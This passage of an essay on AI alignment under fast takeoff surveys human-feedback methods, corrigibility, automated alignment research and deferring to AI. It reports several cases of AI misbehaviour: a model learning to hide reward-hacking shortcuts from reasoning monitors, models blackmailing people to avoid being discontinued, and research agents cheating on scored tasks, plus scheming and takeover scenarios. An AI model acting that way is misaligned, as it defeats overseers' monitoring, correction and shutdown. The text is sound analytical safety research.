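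In the model, a group of people can find 80 per cent of a system's problems. It will never find the other 20 per cent, because it would not occur to anybody in the group to ask the right questions. The group finds half of the findable problems in the first week, another quarter in the next two weeks, another eighth in the four weeks after that, and so on. After t weeks, the percentage of all problems it has found is

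80 × t / (t + 1)

The group would find 40 per cent of the problems after one week, 78.5 per cent after a year and 79.4 per cent after nearly two and a half years. If progress were ten times faster, the group would have only 5.2 weeks for each year's worth of progress and would find 67 per cent. The tenfold loss of time therefore lowers the share found by about 11 percentage points, which is less than the 20 per cent of problems that the group could never have found.

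Wentworth's critics accept the arithmetic but point out that the model assumes failure from the start, because it treats some of the problems nobody can find as fatal, and more time cannot fix those. If there is a chance that none of them is fatal, the outcome may depend on the last few findable problems, which take the longest to find.

We can extend the model slightly by assuming that the group survives only if it finds every fatal problem, and that it finds each one independently of the others. The table gives its chance of survival.

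| Fatal problems | With a year | With 5.2 weeks |
|---|---|---|
| Ten, all findable | 83% | 17% |
| Ten, each with a 20% chance of being unfindable | 9% | 2% |
| Two, each with a 20% chance of being unfindable | 62% | 45% |

An 11-point difference in the share of problems found can become a 66-point difference in the chance of survival. More time helps in every row, but in the second row the group will probably fail however long it has. Wentworth thinks the world resembles that row, since it would take something like a miracle for trial and error to be able to find every fatal problem. The model can show what the two sides would have to estimate, but it can't settle the dispute because nobody knows how many fatal problems there are.

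The model also treats the group's skills as fixed. Over several years people can learn to ask questions that would not have occurred to them at the start, which would make some of the unfindable 20 per cent of problems findable. Wentworth himself hopes for this kind of progress. He thinks researchers could develop mathematical tools for understanding what happens inside an AI system, and agrees that more time would help. He objects to spending that time on trying things and seeing what visibly goes wrong.

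He also worries that that method may hide problems as well as miss them. Companies have a commercial reason to keep training a model until its users stop complaining. This training directly removes only the faults people can see, and it may reward a model for turning visible faults into hidden ones.

### A penalty that hid the evidence

Google has published a case in which something very similar happened by accident. Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and developers read it for signs of misbehaviour. In one training run, a penalty for reward hacking (getting a high score without doing the task properly) also applied to this written reasoning.

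Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), gives results for a small training run that was not part of any production model. Over the course of training, language in which the model openly discussed shortcuts became 61 per cent less frequent, while features of its solutions associated with shortcuts became 26 per cent more common. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2 to 36.4 per cent.

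If those features track the number of shortcuts, then for every 100 shortcuts at the start there were 126 at the end. The number mentioned in the model's reasoning fell from about 89 to 80, while the number left out rose from 11 to 46. Use of the telltale words fell much more steeply than the number of shortcuts mentioned, so the remaining mentions must have contained fewer of those words. Someone who searched the reasoning for them would have concluded that the problem had shrunk by more than half, when it had grown.

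The penalty was probably the cause, because in a comparable run without access to the reasoning, the model mentioned shortcuts at roughly the same rate throughout.

This gives some support to Wentworth's worry about concealment, because training against the visible sign of a fault removed much of the sign but left the fault in place. But the fault was hidden only from people who relied on the written reasoning. Google could still see it in the solutions, which supports the reply that some problems are better hidden than others and that a more thorough search finds more of them.

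That search required a second measure of the same behaviour, a comparison run and somebody to analyse both. A team in a hurry could easily have left out all three, since the most convenient measure already showed a large improvement. Checking the repair may be the easiest of the four steps of correction to skip under time pressure, because by then the problem appears to be solved.

Google's researchers also knew what to look for, because OpenAI had warned in 2025 that models trained against a monitor of their reasoning can learn to hide their intentions. A fault that nobody had yet described would have been harder to recognise, even in the same data.

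## Which safety methods depend on continuing human feedback

Faster AI progress severely weakens safety methods that need a person to check every repair, but it may not weaken methods that people can finish beforehand. A mathematical proof, for example, takes a fixed amount of human work, all of it in advance. Most methods fall between these extremes. Some need new human ratings as a model's behaviour changes, and some need people to inspect each new generation of models.

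The table shows what would happen to eight methods if progress became ten times faster and the number of people stayed the same.

| Method | What people contribute | When | At ten times the pace |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training on human ratings | Comparisons of answers | Throughout | A tenth as many new ratings for each year's worth of progress |
| Amplification | Answers written with a model's help, and inspections | Each time the model changes | Ten times as many inspections a year, or ten times as much change between them |
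| Debate | Verdicts on arguments between copies of a model | Throughout training | Too few verdicts, unless another model predicts them |
| Training on written principles | The principles, and checks on how models apply them | Mostly before training | Training keeps up, but the checks do not |
| Interpretability checks | Tools, and judgements about what they reveal | Between generations | Less time for each check, and tools that go out of date sooner |
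| Corrigibility | Training that instils it, then corrections | Before the rise and during it | The AI still accepts corrections, but people have less time to decide on them |
| AI limited to narrow tasks | Limits, and decisions based on the results | Before and throughout | People hold up progress, and general AI pulls ahead |
| Formal guarantees | A definition of safety and a proof | Before the rise | No change, if the proof covers later generations |

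### Ratings and written principles

In reinforcement learning from human feedback, a reward model scores most outputs. Some researchers hope to align a model with only a few hundred hours of human feedback, which a company could collect for each new model even if it built one every month. A fast takeoff is therefore more likely to leave developers short of good ratings than short of ratings overall, because raters would have to judge unfamiliar kinds of work with less time to learn how it goes wrong.

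*Without specific countermeasures, the easiest path to transformative AI* (Cotra, 2022) described how training on human feedback could end in disaster. In its scenario, a company trains one model on human ratings of many difficult tasks and takes only the most obvious precautions. Raters make systematic mistakes, so a model that understands the raters well can score higher by sometimes deceiving them. Giving it a low score when they catch it may only teach it to deceive more carefully. Later, many copies of the model work on science and technology. People keep rewarding results that look good, but understand less and less of how the copies got them. Cotra did not think such a rapid takeoff was the most likely kind, but found it significantly scarier than a slower one because people would have much less time to develop safer training methods or experiment on earlier models.

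Written principles reduce the need for human ratings. In Anthropic's constitutional AI, people write the principles, and a language model revises its own answers to fit them and is then trained on the revisions. The model can do this as fast as its chips allow, so feedback can keep up with faster AI development. But the model also interprets the principles in each case. If it misinterprets one, later models may be trained on the error, so people still have to check that the answers match what they meant by the principles.

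### Amplification and debate

Amplification and debate are meant to let people judge work that they could not judge alone. *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (Hubinger, 2020) includes both in its comparison.

In amplification, a person answers a question with help from the current model, for example by splitting the question into smaller ones for the model to answer. The developer trains the model to imitate their joint answers. The person then repeats the process with the improved model.

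Suppose a person has an hour for each question and can ask the model five smaller questions. The first model imitates a person working alone, so each of its answers is equivalent to an hour of thought. The second imitates a person who can also draw on five such answers, for a total of six hours. The third model's answers represent 31 hours of thought, the fourth's 156 and the fifth's 781, though nobody has spent more than an hour on any question. These figures assume that the models imitate perfectly and that people can split every hard question into easier ones. Hubinger points out that splitting might not work for problems that need a flash of insight.

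One of the eleven proposals combines amplification with intermittent oversight. Each time the model's imitation target changes, a person inspects the model with the help of an earlier version. They look for deception or other dangerous behaviour, using tools that show how the model works internally and inputs designed to provoke such behaviour.

The amount of human input in this proposal depends on the number of changes to the model rather than the number of months. At ten times the pace, a company would have to inspect the model ten times as often or let it change ten times as much between inspections. Larger gaps are risky. Hubinger thought inspections would probably have to be frequent enough to catch deception as soon as it appears, because a model that is already deceptive may start to hide the signs. The schedule does ensure that the inspectors are at least as capable as anything the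 model has learned to imitate, but the model could still become more capable than them by finding a more efficient way to do the same work. Hiding deception could also be easier than detecting it.

Developers could save human time by having the model answer some of the questions in place of people. If it answered nine in ten, the same staff could keep up with development at ten times the pace, provided the model was a good substitute for them on the questions they never saw.

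A related proposal trains the model on the inspectors' verdicts throughout, so that it never becomes deceptive. This could take much more oversight. The model may also learn to pass inspection without becoming safe, much as the model in Google's accidental experiment stopped mentioning its shortcuts.

In debate, the developer trains a model to win arguments against a copy of itself in front of a human judge. The first debater chooses an answer and defends it, and the second argues for an alternative. The judge only has to decide who argued better, without solving the problem themselves. In the version Hubinger considered, each debater can question earlier copies of the other, which makes it harder for a debater to change its story halfway through. Each can also win by showing the judge evidence of dangerous thinking inside its opponent.

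Researchers have proved that, in a debate with cross-examination, arbitrarily strong debaters can convince a judge of modest ability of the right answer to any problem in a class called NEXP, which includes problems whose solutions would be far too long for anyone to read. Real debaters are not arbitrarily strong, however, and Hubinger considered it an open question whether honesty would be the winning strategy. A true answer could lose because the argument for it has more parts and is harder to defend.

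Debate needs human verdicts during training, which limits how much training a developer can do. Training another model to predict the verdicts would let debates run at any speed, but the debaters would learn to persuade that model, including in cases where it mispredicts the human verdict.

Hubinger reviewed eleven proposals, six of which use some form of amplification, and judged each by four criteria: whether people would want a model to pursue the training objective, whether the model would pursue it, whether a developer could do the training without losing its lead, and whether the resulting system would be useful enough. Hubinger did not treat takeoff speed as a separate criterion and left most of the questions about alignment open.

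### Alignment training since 2020

Five years later Hubinger, by then at Anthropic, wrote in *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (2025) that alignment training for released models still relied heavily on people reviewing the results and trying again. He considered most current models pretty well aligned, but thought developers had so far faced only the easy version of the problem, in which people can read what a model did and tell whether it was wrong.

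In *Alignment is not solved* (2026), Jan Leike, who also works on alignment at Anthropic, describes the recent progress. In automated auditing, an AI agent tries to get a model to misbehave, for instance by making it believe it will be shut down unless it harms people, and another model judges how the model behaves. By this measure, Anthropic's models became much better aligned between May and November 2025. Some earlier models had been willing to blackmail people to avoid being discontinued. A few sets of example answers, training prompts and artificial reward data cut this kind of misbehaviour to almost nothing.

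These methods are quick and largely automatic, which is encouraging if human time runs short. But they work partly because people can still read the outputs when they make training data and evaluate progress. Without that, Leike writes, the work would be like trying to improve a score on a test "that you can't look at and don't fully trust". For much of 2025, Anthropic's research on scalable oversight focused on difficult tasks without clear right answers, the kind that amplification and debate are meant for, and made little progress.

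Models have since produced work that reviewers struggle to check, such as the incorrect proofs from Mythos Preview. Hubinger argues in *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* that developers will eventually need to "one-shot" alignment because outputs will become too hard to judge. They would design a training setup that they are confident in beforehand, even though they can't follow everything in it or reliably test the result. A shortage of time during a fast takeoff would create the same need. Hubinger suspects that the best evidence for such a setup will come from tests on model organisms, which are models that researchers have deliberately given a fault so that they know what to look for. Researchers can do these tests before a takeoff begins.

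### Inspection, narrow tasks and proof

Interpretability is the study of a model's internal workings. Inspecting these between generations gives developers what the researcher Chris Olah calls a "mulligan", a chance to throw a model away and start again. Hubinger thinks such inspections could remain useful after checks on behaviour stop working. A more capable model is better at acting aligned in a test, but it is not clear that it is better at avoiding thoughts about the test, which an inspection might detect.

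Yudkowsky objects in MIRI's *AGI Ruin* (2022) that finding out a model is plotting does not tell anybody how to build a more powerful model that doesn't plot. He also objects that training against a detector of bad thoughts rewards thoughts that the detector misses, which is the same flaw as in Google's penalty.

Quintin Pope argues in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn* (2023) that most alignment methods will carry over as AI improves, except interpretability, because different model designs need different tools. If AI progress sped up tenfold, AI researchers might change the design several times a year. People would then have to rebuild their interpretability tools each time or trust AI to do it.

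AI with more limited abilities could also need less oversight. Hubinger's 2020 comparison includes three proposals of this kind. Microscope AI would learn to predict data, and people would study what it had learned and make all the decisions themselves. STEM AI would work only on science, engineering and mathematics. It would have no detailed knowledge of people, so it would be much less able to trick them. In narrow reward modelling, people would train an agent for one kind of task, and it would stop whenever it encountered something too unfamiliar.

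Microscope AI keeps people involved, but its users would soon fall behind if progress elsewhere sped up tenfold. STEM AI could go much faster, but Hubinger notes that it could not do alignment research, which requires thinking about people. It might therefore help developers build more powerful AI without helping them make that AI safe. Yudkowsky objects to the whole approach of limiting what an AI can do, because limiting one system does not stop another developer from building a stronger one. He also doubts that the limits would hold, because skills learned for one task carry over to similar tasks, just as a system trained to drive red cars could also drive blue ones.

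A formal guarantee would be a mathematical proof that a system, and every successor it builds, has some safety property. Speed would affect this method least, because people would do all the work beforehand. It is hard to know what to prove, though. According to MIRI, its researchers tried and failed to find a formula for an agent that would let people shut it down but wouldn't try to cause its own shutdown. AI could speed up the search for proofs, but people would still have to decide whether the property was the right one.

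Yudkowsky would accept a powerful AI without proof of safety if it did its job with a less than 50 per cent chance of killing more than a billion people. He thinks current methods are not on course to achieve even that.

### Planning for a sudden jump

Yudkowsky's general rule, as Rob Bensinger of MIRI explained in the discussion of Ben Pace's 2019 post *Useful does not mean secure*, is that a safety method should not break if capability gain suddenly speeds up. Yudkowsky does expect very fast gains, on a timescale of a year or less, but the rule does not depend on that forecast. A security engineer would not leave a system open to an attack just because it seemed unlikely, and developers likewise should not rely on slow progress even if they expect it.

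The rule comes with an extreme test, in which developers imagine that their AI suddenly knows every fact and can bring about any outcome it chooses. If the result would be catastrophic, only the AI's lack of ability is preventing a catastrophe, and developers should treat that as a bug.

Any method that relies on people correcting the AI as it improves would fail if its capabilities jumped suddenly, because people would have no time to correct it. A method could work only if the AI's aims, or the limits on what it thinks about, were right before the jump. Self-improvement is therefore also a safety problem. *Averting the convergent instrumental strategy of self-improvement* argues that the first highly capable systems should probably not improve themselves as quickly as possible. A simple block would not be enough, since a system with a reason to improve itself would look for ways around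 it.

A second reason to do this work in advance is that safeguards may fail together. If AI capabilities rise slowly, developers might be able to repair safeguards one at a time, but MIRI warns in its list of dangers that a fast rise could break many of the assumptions behind them at once.

Rohin Shah, another alignment researcher, replied to Bensinger that a method that passed the test would be better but would take a lot more time and effort, which developers may not have. Shah hoped instead that failures short of catastrophe would reveal dangers nobody had imagined, so that people could plan for them. He was assuming a continuous takeoff, and expected to be much less optimistic about a discontinuous one. They therefore disagree about methods partly because they disagree about what takeoff will be like.

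Christiano's approach is to maintain alignment at each small step, with each system helping people train and check a slightly more capable one. *Short timelines and slow, continuous takeoff as the safest path to AGI* gives the example of using GPT-5 to align GPT-6, and points out that continuity makes this more likely to work even if takeoff is fairly fast. The steps can come quickly as long as each is small enough for the previous system to handle and does not require people to invent a new method.

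Christiano compared this with cryptography. Writing an encryption library and first scaling it up take a lot of work. After that, when eavesdroppers get faster computers, users only have to choose larger security settings. If alignment is similar, people can do most of the work early, on weak systems whose failures are not catastrophic, and a tenfold increase in pace would do little damage. Christiano put the chance that alignment scales this well at more than one in three, and understood Yudkowsky to put it below one in ten.

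Christiano's estimate is consistent with an almost two-in-three chance that alignment needs continual repairs as AI improves. A fast takeoff would leave much less time for them. Christiano took this possibility seriously and wanted institutions that would make those repairs feasible.

Yudkowsky doubted that a complicated chain of systems training other systems would work with only about six months of extra effort. He compared it to generative adversarial networks, in which developers train two neural networks against each other. He thought these had taken a long time to become reliable. Christiano answered that their inventor had got them working on the first night, that their later instability was predictable, and that it would be fine if alignment went about as well. He also expected developers to have many attempts on smaller systems first.

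### Corrigibility

Corrigibility is an AI system's disposition to accept correction, modification and shutdown. It keeps the AI from resisting when people intervene, but it does not give them more time to do so. Christiano's essay *Corrigibility* (2017) uses the word more broadly, for an AI that also helps people find its mistakes, keeps them informed and leaves them in effective control.

Christiano argues that a corrigible system would want its successors to share its overseers' preferences, whereas most systems would want successors that share their own, including any errors. Even if the corrigible system knows its overseers' preferences only roughly, it knows that they would like it to know them better, so errors should shrink from one generation to the next. Christiano calls this a "broad basin of attraction" and compares it to walking along the bottom of a ravine instead of a balance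 beam.

If Christiano is right, speed matters much less. Suppose each generation adds 2 points of error to what it inherits. Without correction, the error reaches 24 points after 12 generations and keeps growing. If each generation also removes a quarter of the error it inherits, the total never exceeds 8 points, whether a generation takes a year or a week. But if a system stops correcting itself once its error passes 6 points, that happens in the fifth generation, and the error only grows from there. The argument depends on how much error a system can have and still seek correction from people.

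Yudkowsky and Christiano agree more about corrigibility than their dispute suggests. Yudkowsky thinks it probably has a core simpler than the whole of human values. Christiano gave only about even odds that there is a clean concept of it that people could state in advance and that would matter for analysing AI. They disagree about whether training would instil corrigibility and whether it would survive as the system became more capable.

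Christiano expects corrigible behaviour to be fairly easy to learn. An AI does not need a detailed understanding of people to predict that they want it to turn off when they press the off button, or that they don't want it to lie. More capable systems should be better at such predictions, and developers will see well in advance whether weaker ones can make them. He would have people supervise the AI's reasoning step by step, so that it learns corrigibility as part of how it thinks. He concedes that corrigibility learned this way could still fail in unfamiliar situations.

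Yudkowsky thinks deference goes against the way capable minds work. An agent with almost any goal has a reason to avoid shutdown, because it could not achieve the goal afterwards. MIRI compares training it to accept shutdown with taking a system that has mastered arithmetic and teaching it, as a special case, that 222 + 222 = 555. The system may give that answer in training, but the exception will probably break on very different problems. Yudkowsky accepts that a highly capable mind with a stable exception of this kind could exist, but he doubts that training on examples labelled by people would find it. He also thinks that the first system in Christiano's chain would already have to be dangerously capable to build corrigible successors better than ordinary training could.

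Models have recently resorted to blackmail to avoid being discontinued, although nobody meant to teach them that, which fits Yudkowsky's view that resistance comes naturally to capable agents. Simple training then almost eliminated the behaviour, as Christiano would expect. Neither result shows how a system far more capable than people would behave.

Potham (2025) proposes making corrigibility an AI's only goal, building on work by the researcher Max Harms. Other designs treat corrigibility as a limit on another goal, such as making the world good, and that goal gives the AI a reason to resist correction. An AI with no other goal should not have that reason. According to Wilbin's 2026 interview with Harms, essentially nobody has tested the idea, and there have been no benchmarks or training runs so far.

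Even a perfectly corrigible AI needs people to decide what to correct. If events moved ten times faster, people would have a tenth of the time for each decision, unless the AI slowed down. The AI could also help them see what they were missing. Christiano's broad definition of corrigibility includes such help, but a system that merely accepts shutdown might not offer it.

### Choosing research for a fast or slow takeoff

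The takeoff speed researchers expect also affects which of these methods they should work on now. In 2022 Shlegeris argued that, in a fast takeoff, the risk of an AI takeover would never look much more obvious than it did then. Few new people would join the work, so researchers who were already worried should assume they had to solve the technical problem themselves. In a slow takeoff, milder versions of the problem would appear in commercial products, and companies would assign many people to them. The researchers who were already worried would then do more good by figuring out what industry would neglect.

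Shlegeris expected companies, for commercial reasons, to find ways to get more out of each human rating, and he was not very excited about others working on that. He was keener on helping people oversee work they find hard to judge, a problem he expected the wider field to put off. He had also come to see amplification mainly as a forecast of how future developers might align their systems, a view that the slogan "futurism, not a proposal" exaggerated only slightly.

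Leike's account of 2025 partly fits this prediction. Developers quickly reduced the misbehaviour they could see, but made little progress on tasks that are hard to judge. Anthropic spent much of the year trying to make progress on those tasks, so neglect does not explain why there was so little.

Critics of Shlegeris argued that even a slow takeoff might not bring much useful help from industry. If companies' training hides faults, as Wentworth fears, the danger may never become obvious. Companies' fixes could also be too specific to teach them much about alignment in general, as when a company makes a self-driving car behave well with a thousand special patches. If the critics are right, worried researchers have to do most of the important work whether takeoff is slow or fast.

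Progress since 2022 has been gradual enough for industry to take up alignment, but it could still become much faster. Anyone who expects this speedup should prioritise problems that industry is neglecting now and that people would have no time to solve later.

### Whether faster training can replace human time

Each new model can receive as much alignment training as before even with less human time, because computers do most of the work after people have trained a reward model or written a set of principles. If training becomes ten times faster, alignment training can too.

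Pope supports this objection by comparing eight alignment techniques with eleven recent advances in AI capability. He expects no catastrophic conflict in any of the 88 possible pairs, even though the developers of the advances were not trying to keep the older techniques working. For example, a new model design might make existing settings for training on human feedback work less well, but ordinary engineering could fix that. Researchers could test the claim now by picking a technique and an advance at random and measuring whether the advance makes the technique less effective.

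One reply in the discussion of *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn* is that an AI's behaviour depends on what it believes and what it can do. A sudden gain in general ability would change both, so misalignment might begin then. Past advances are weaker evidence about such a gain than about further advances of the same kind.

Pope is more worried about AI systems that repeatedly refine their own training data, as in constitutional AI. A model's values depend more on its data than on its design, and repeated refinement could move the model away from values people would accept. He still considers the risk manageable, because training a model to act in a certain way mostly makes it act that way in similar situations.

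The objection also depends on the feedback signal being accurate for the new model's behaviour as well as the old one's, and on any errors being roughly random. A reward model that misjudges one comparison in ten at random still pushes the model the right way nine times in ten, so more comparisons can make up for the errors. But human raters make regular, predictable mistakes, as noted in MIRI's list, and more comparisons do not cancel those out.

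Suppose a model gives one answer with false confidence for every 90 sound ones. Raters like the confidence, so each round of training doubles the ratio of flawed to sound answers. The training is as effective as before, but it is making the model worse. After seven rounds there are 128 flawed answers for every 90 sound ones, so 59 per cent of all answers are flawed. People have seven months to notice if each round takes a month, but only three weeks if training runs ten times as fast.

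*Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026) argues that when AI agents do alignment research, training will leave mostly the mistakes that human reviewers are least likely to catch.

A developer could try to avoid the need for continuing human feedback by using a very good model of human judgement. Before an important decision, the AI would predict what a committee of people would conclude after careful discussion, and treat the prediction as feedback without the committee having to meet. But somebody would still have to establish that the predictions were accurate, including on questions that no committee had considered.

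Faster training can therefore replace much of the human work of supplying feedback, but not the work of checking it. Although checking may take far fewer hours, people have to repeat it whenever a model starts to do something new, which would happen about ten times as often at ten times the pace.

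## Using AI systems to do the overseeing

People cannot work ten times faster when AI progress speeds up tenfold, but AI systems might, and a developer can run many copies of them. If these systems can check new models reliably, they can replace the missing human input, and the fourth premise of the argument is false. In Anthropic's test of permission prompts, an automatic check blocked far more dangerous commands than the hired testers did, but those commands were easy to recognise. It is much less clear that AI can take over work that nobody knows how to check, such as deciding whether the next model is safe to build.

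### Eight years of work in two months

In the discussion of MIRI's *The Problem*, Ryan Greenblatt, the chief scientist at Redwood Research, estimated how much safety work AI could do. In his scenario, a company has AI systems that are almost perfectly aligned and slightly better than top human experts at AI research, safety research and philosophy. Each copy works at 50 times human speed, and together they do about 3 million years of human work in a calendar year. The company spends a fifth of its resources on aligning future models and the rest on making them more capable.

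Three million divided by 50 gives 60,000 copies running at once, of which 12,000 work on alignment. In two months, each of these does 100 months of work, or just over eight years. Greenblatt rounds this to eight years of work by 10,000 top experts. In six months, each copy would do 25 years of work.

Greenblatt says the estimate is very uncertain. But even if it were ten times too high, the company would still have the equivalent of 1,200 experts working for eight years. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, similarly imagines millions of copies working at 10 to 100 times human speed, though the physical world or other software might slow them down.

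If AI labour drives a fast takeoff, the same labour is available for safety, so alignment would not necessarily be short of it. In Greenblatt's imaginary company, one AI system works on alignment for every four working on capabilities, whether a given advance takes a year or a month. Calendar time then matters less than how much alignment work each advance requires. Greenblatt concludes that anyone who still expects things to go wrong from this starting point must think that takeoff is very fast or that alignment is very difficult, perhaps because it needs a lot of computing power.

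### Why more labour might not be enough

A member of MIRI's staff replied that the estimate begs the question because it assumes the AI systems are already aligned. Greenblatt does not take alignment for granted, and gives roughly a 40 per cent chance that systems at this level would be scheming if nobody made a special effort to prevent it. A scheming system secretly works against its developers while appearing to be aligned. If the 12,000 experts were scheming, their speed would make matters worse.

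Some of the work also can't go 50 times faster. If experiments that AI cannot speed up take a fifth of a research project's time, and the rest goes 50 times faster, the whole project goes only 4.6 times faster. Two months then produce about nine months of progress instead of eight years. Greenblatt accepts that the company would have little computing power for each year of AI labour, but points out that this hardly limits purely theoretical work.

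The hardest problem may be recognising good results. MIRI doubts that even a well-funded crash programme could identify an alignment method that works, because too few experts can tell good proposals from bad ones. MIRI is writing about programmes run by people, but using AI systems as additional researchers would not automatically solve this problem.

Suppose AI researchers propose 1,000 alignment methods, and ten of them work. A reviewer approves 90 per cent of the working methods and 5 per cent of the others, so it approves nine that work and about 50 that do not. Only about 15 per cent of the approved methods work. If the researchers produce 10,000 methods of the same quality, the reviewer approves ten times as many, and the share that work is still about 15 per cent.

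The company could spend its extra labour on reviewing instead. If three reviewers judged every method independently and the company accepted only those all three approved, about 98 per cent of the accepted methods would work. If the three reviewers were copies of one model and made the same mistakes, the figure would stay at 15 per cent. AI labour can therefore make up for mediocre judgement only to the extent that the reviewers make different mistakes.

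### Experiments in automated alignment research

The best-known test of AI doing this kind of research is Anthropic's April 2026 experiment, in which a weak model supervises a stronger one. The weak model stands in for people, and the strong model for AI that people can no longer judge. *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* (Wen, Qiu and colleagues) scores each training method by how much of the gap between the two models it closes. If the weak model is right 60 per cent of the time, and the strong model would be right 80 per cent after training on correct answers, a method that gets the strong model to 70 per cent scores 0.5.

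The two researchers spent their week tuning four existing methods and reached 0.23. Nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 reached 0.97 after working for a total of 800 hours over five days, which cost about $18,000. There was no limit on how often the copies could submit results for scoring. The task was to predict which of two chat replies people would prefer, and both models were small.

The agents' best method also did well on mathematics, scoring 0.94, but scored only 0.47 on code, according to Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026). The runner-up scored 0.75 on mathematics and made the results on code worse. When Wen and colleagues tried one of the agents' methods on Claude Sonnet 4, using Anthropic's own training systems, the gain was half a point, which could have been noise. They suspect they applied the method badly. Anthropic's summary calls it the agents' most effective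 method, but Wen and colleagues describe it as one that had scored 0.78 on the original task. They also say that the agents' ideas tend to exploit features of the particular models and data they were developed on.

The experiment also shows that copies of a model are not as useful as the same number of different people. Each agent started with a different, deliberately vague suggestion about where to look. Without these suggestions, the agents soon settled on similar ideas and scored well below 0.97, though still nearly three times as high as the researchers. The 12,000 copies in Greenblatt's estimate may therefore be worth far fewer than 12,000 experts if they think alike.

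The agents also cheated. One noticed that the most common answer to each math problem was usually correct, so it ignored the weak teacher and told the strong model to choose that answer. Another, which was supposed to predict whether code was correct, ran the code against some tests. Anthropic caught these tricks and disqualified the results. It expects the main difficulty in alignment research to shift from coming up with ideas to evaluating them.

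In August, a second study came closer to testing what a chain of AI systems would have to do. Anthropic asked Claude Sonnet 5 to fix alignment failures in a more capable model, an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 that had not yet had most of its alignment training. Sonnet 5 tried more than 50 solutions within 60 hours, and the best one closed 65 per cent of the gap between the early version's safety scores and perfect scores. The released version of Opus 4.8 closed 72 per cent. The weaker model therefore did nearly as well as Anthropic's normal process, at least on the ten kinds of failure in the study.

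In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) say they chose those ten partly because public benchmarks can measure them. They cite a warning by Bowkis and colleagues that automated research is more dangerous on tasks where flawed human judgement lets errors through. The study did not test whether the improvements would survive a lot of further training on other tasks. The researchers also had Opus 4.8 monitor 1,601 research runs by AI agents, and it found attempts to cheat in 2.4 per cent of them. Anthropic is cautiously optimistic that it caught most of the cheating, because the model's attempts to misbehave still tend to show up in its written reasoning. It warns that this may not be true of future models.

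These results are strong evidence that AI can replace human labour when there is a reliable score to improve, but much weaker evidence that it can replace the people who decide what to score.

### AI systems that check each other

Anthropic found that its automated code reviewer would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on claude.ai, its chat site. Very good engineers had missed those bugs, so catching a third is useful. But if each engineer merges eight times as much code, with the same number of bugs per line, removing a third of the bugs still leaves more than five times as many as before.

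The looking-back test may also make automated review look better than it is. People wrote much of the code behind the old incidents, and an AI reviewer is likely to have different blind spots from theirs. When Claude reviews code that Claude wrote, the author and the reviewer may miss the same things.

Anthropic found that teams of agents produced more effective solutions than single agents, but less aligned ones. Tests on single agents could therefore make a team look safer than it is.

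### Deferring to AIs

If people can no longer check the work at all, they have to decide whether to trust the systems doing it. Deferring to AIs means letting them do nearly all safety work and strategic decision-making, including aligning their successors. Redwood Research's *How do we (more) safely defer to AIs?* describes this as the best option available to a developer that is in a great hurry and cannot get more time, but says that the risks would be huge and that more time would be much better. People would still decide long-term questions, such as how to govern the world, and the AI systems would have to remain corrigible.

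Before that point, developers can get useful work from AI they do not trust by limiting what it can do and checking what it produces. Redwood Research expects this approach to become infeasible once systems are capable enough. It also expects people to hand over some tasks before others. For instance, they might keep making the strategic decisions until a later system was good enough at those too.

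The first systems that people defer to must not be scheming. Commercial pressure will not ensure this, because a scheming system that is waiting for its chance looks at least as good to customers as an aligned one. The systems must also be good at work that nobody can check, such as foreseeing new safety problems and deciding when not to build a more capable system. They must stay aligned and sensible, without drifting into shared delusions, while up to hundreds of thousands of copies do the equivalent of decades of work.

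Redwood suggests aiming for AI systems whose judgement matches that of top human safety researchers. The obvious objection is that these researchers disagree about almost everything important, so many of them must have poor judgement. Redwood replies that poor judgement might make the work several times slower, but that AI systems with the judgement of any of several thoughtful researchers would probably do well enough. Such systems could do enough work to pursue many approaches at once and to settle some of the disagreements by experiment.

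Redwood Research is very uncertain how developers would estimate the chance that deferring to a given system would go well. It expects that developers in a hurry could not be confident of reaching any particular target, and would have to defer once their best guess was that the alternatives were worse.

### Why defer early

Redwood recommends deferring to systems only slightly more capable than the job requires. It expects more capable systems to be more likely to scheme and better at hiding it. Less capable systems are easier to oversee during training, and if they turn out to be misaligned, people have a somewhat better chance of recovering.

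A more capable system would work faster, but waiting for one would save little time overall. Suppose people need three months to prepare for the handover, and the AI systems then do work that would take people 20 months. At 20 times human speed this work takes one month, so the whole process takes four months. At 500 times human speed it takes about a day, and the total is still just over three months. The first systems could also work out for themselves whether to hand over to a more capable one.

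However, there might be no level of AI capability at which it is safe to defer. Safety research involves problems with very little data, so AI may need to learn from a few examples as efficiently as the best human experts. A system that learned this efficiently could also train on far more data than anyone sees in a lifetime, and might soon become vastly superhuman. Redwood guesses that deferring does not require such efficient learning, but is not confident.

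### Ten handovers

After people defer to AI systems, those systems build a more capable generation and hand over to it, and each later generation does the same. If alignment has a 95 per cent chance of surviving each handover, independently of the others, it has about a 60 per cent chance of surviving ten. With a 99 per cent chance each time, the chance of failure over ten handovers is still about one in ten. A company that built a new generation every month would get through ten handovers in less than a year.

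Redwood hopes that if the first handover is to systems that are good enough, they will work on making their successors more aligned, wiser and more competent, and that those successors will do the same. Redwood calls the range of starting points from which this would happen the "Basin of Good Deference". It extends Christiano's idea that corrigible systems would help people make them more corrigible. A system in this basin also needs good judgement, because a system that wants to help could still cause a catastrophe by building something too capable too soon.

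The table shows how much depends on whether the risk falls or rises along the chain. The rates of change are illustrative.

| Risk of failure at the first handover | At each later handover | Chance of surviving ten |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | The same | 60% |
| 1% | The same | 90% |
| 5% | Half the previous risk | 90% |
| 5% | A quarter higher than the previous risk | 15% |

If the risk halves with each handover, about half of the total risk comes from the first, and a hundred handovers are hardly more dangerous than ten. People who believe in the basin therefore concentrate on the first systems and worry less about how many generations follow.

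Risk might fall with each generation, because each only has to align a slightly more capable one and has more and better labour to do it with. It might instead rise, because each generation is also harder to understand and better at deceiving the one before. MIRI would add that later problems may not show up in the early handovers, between systems too weak to take over. Redwood is fairly confident that something like the basin exists, but accepts that it is unclear how the basin would work or how hard it would be to reach. The August experiment, in which Sonnet 5 trained a stronger model, is some evidence that a single step is possible. No experiment has yet followed a chain of several steps, with each system choosing how to align the next.

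### The cost of staying in the basin

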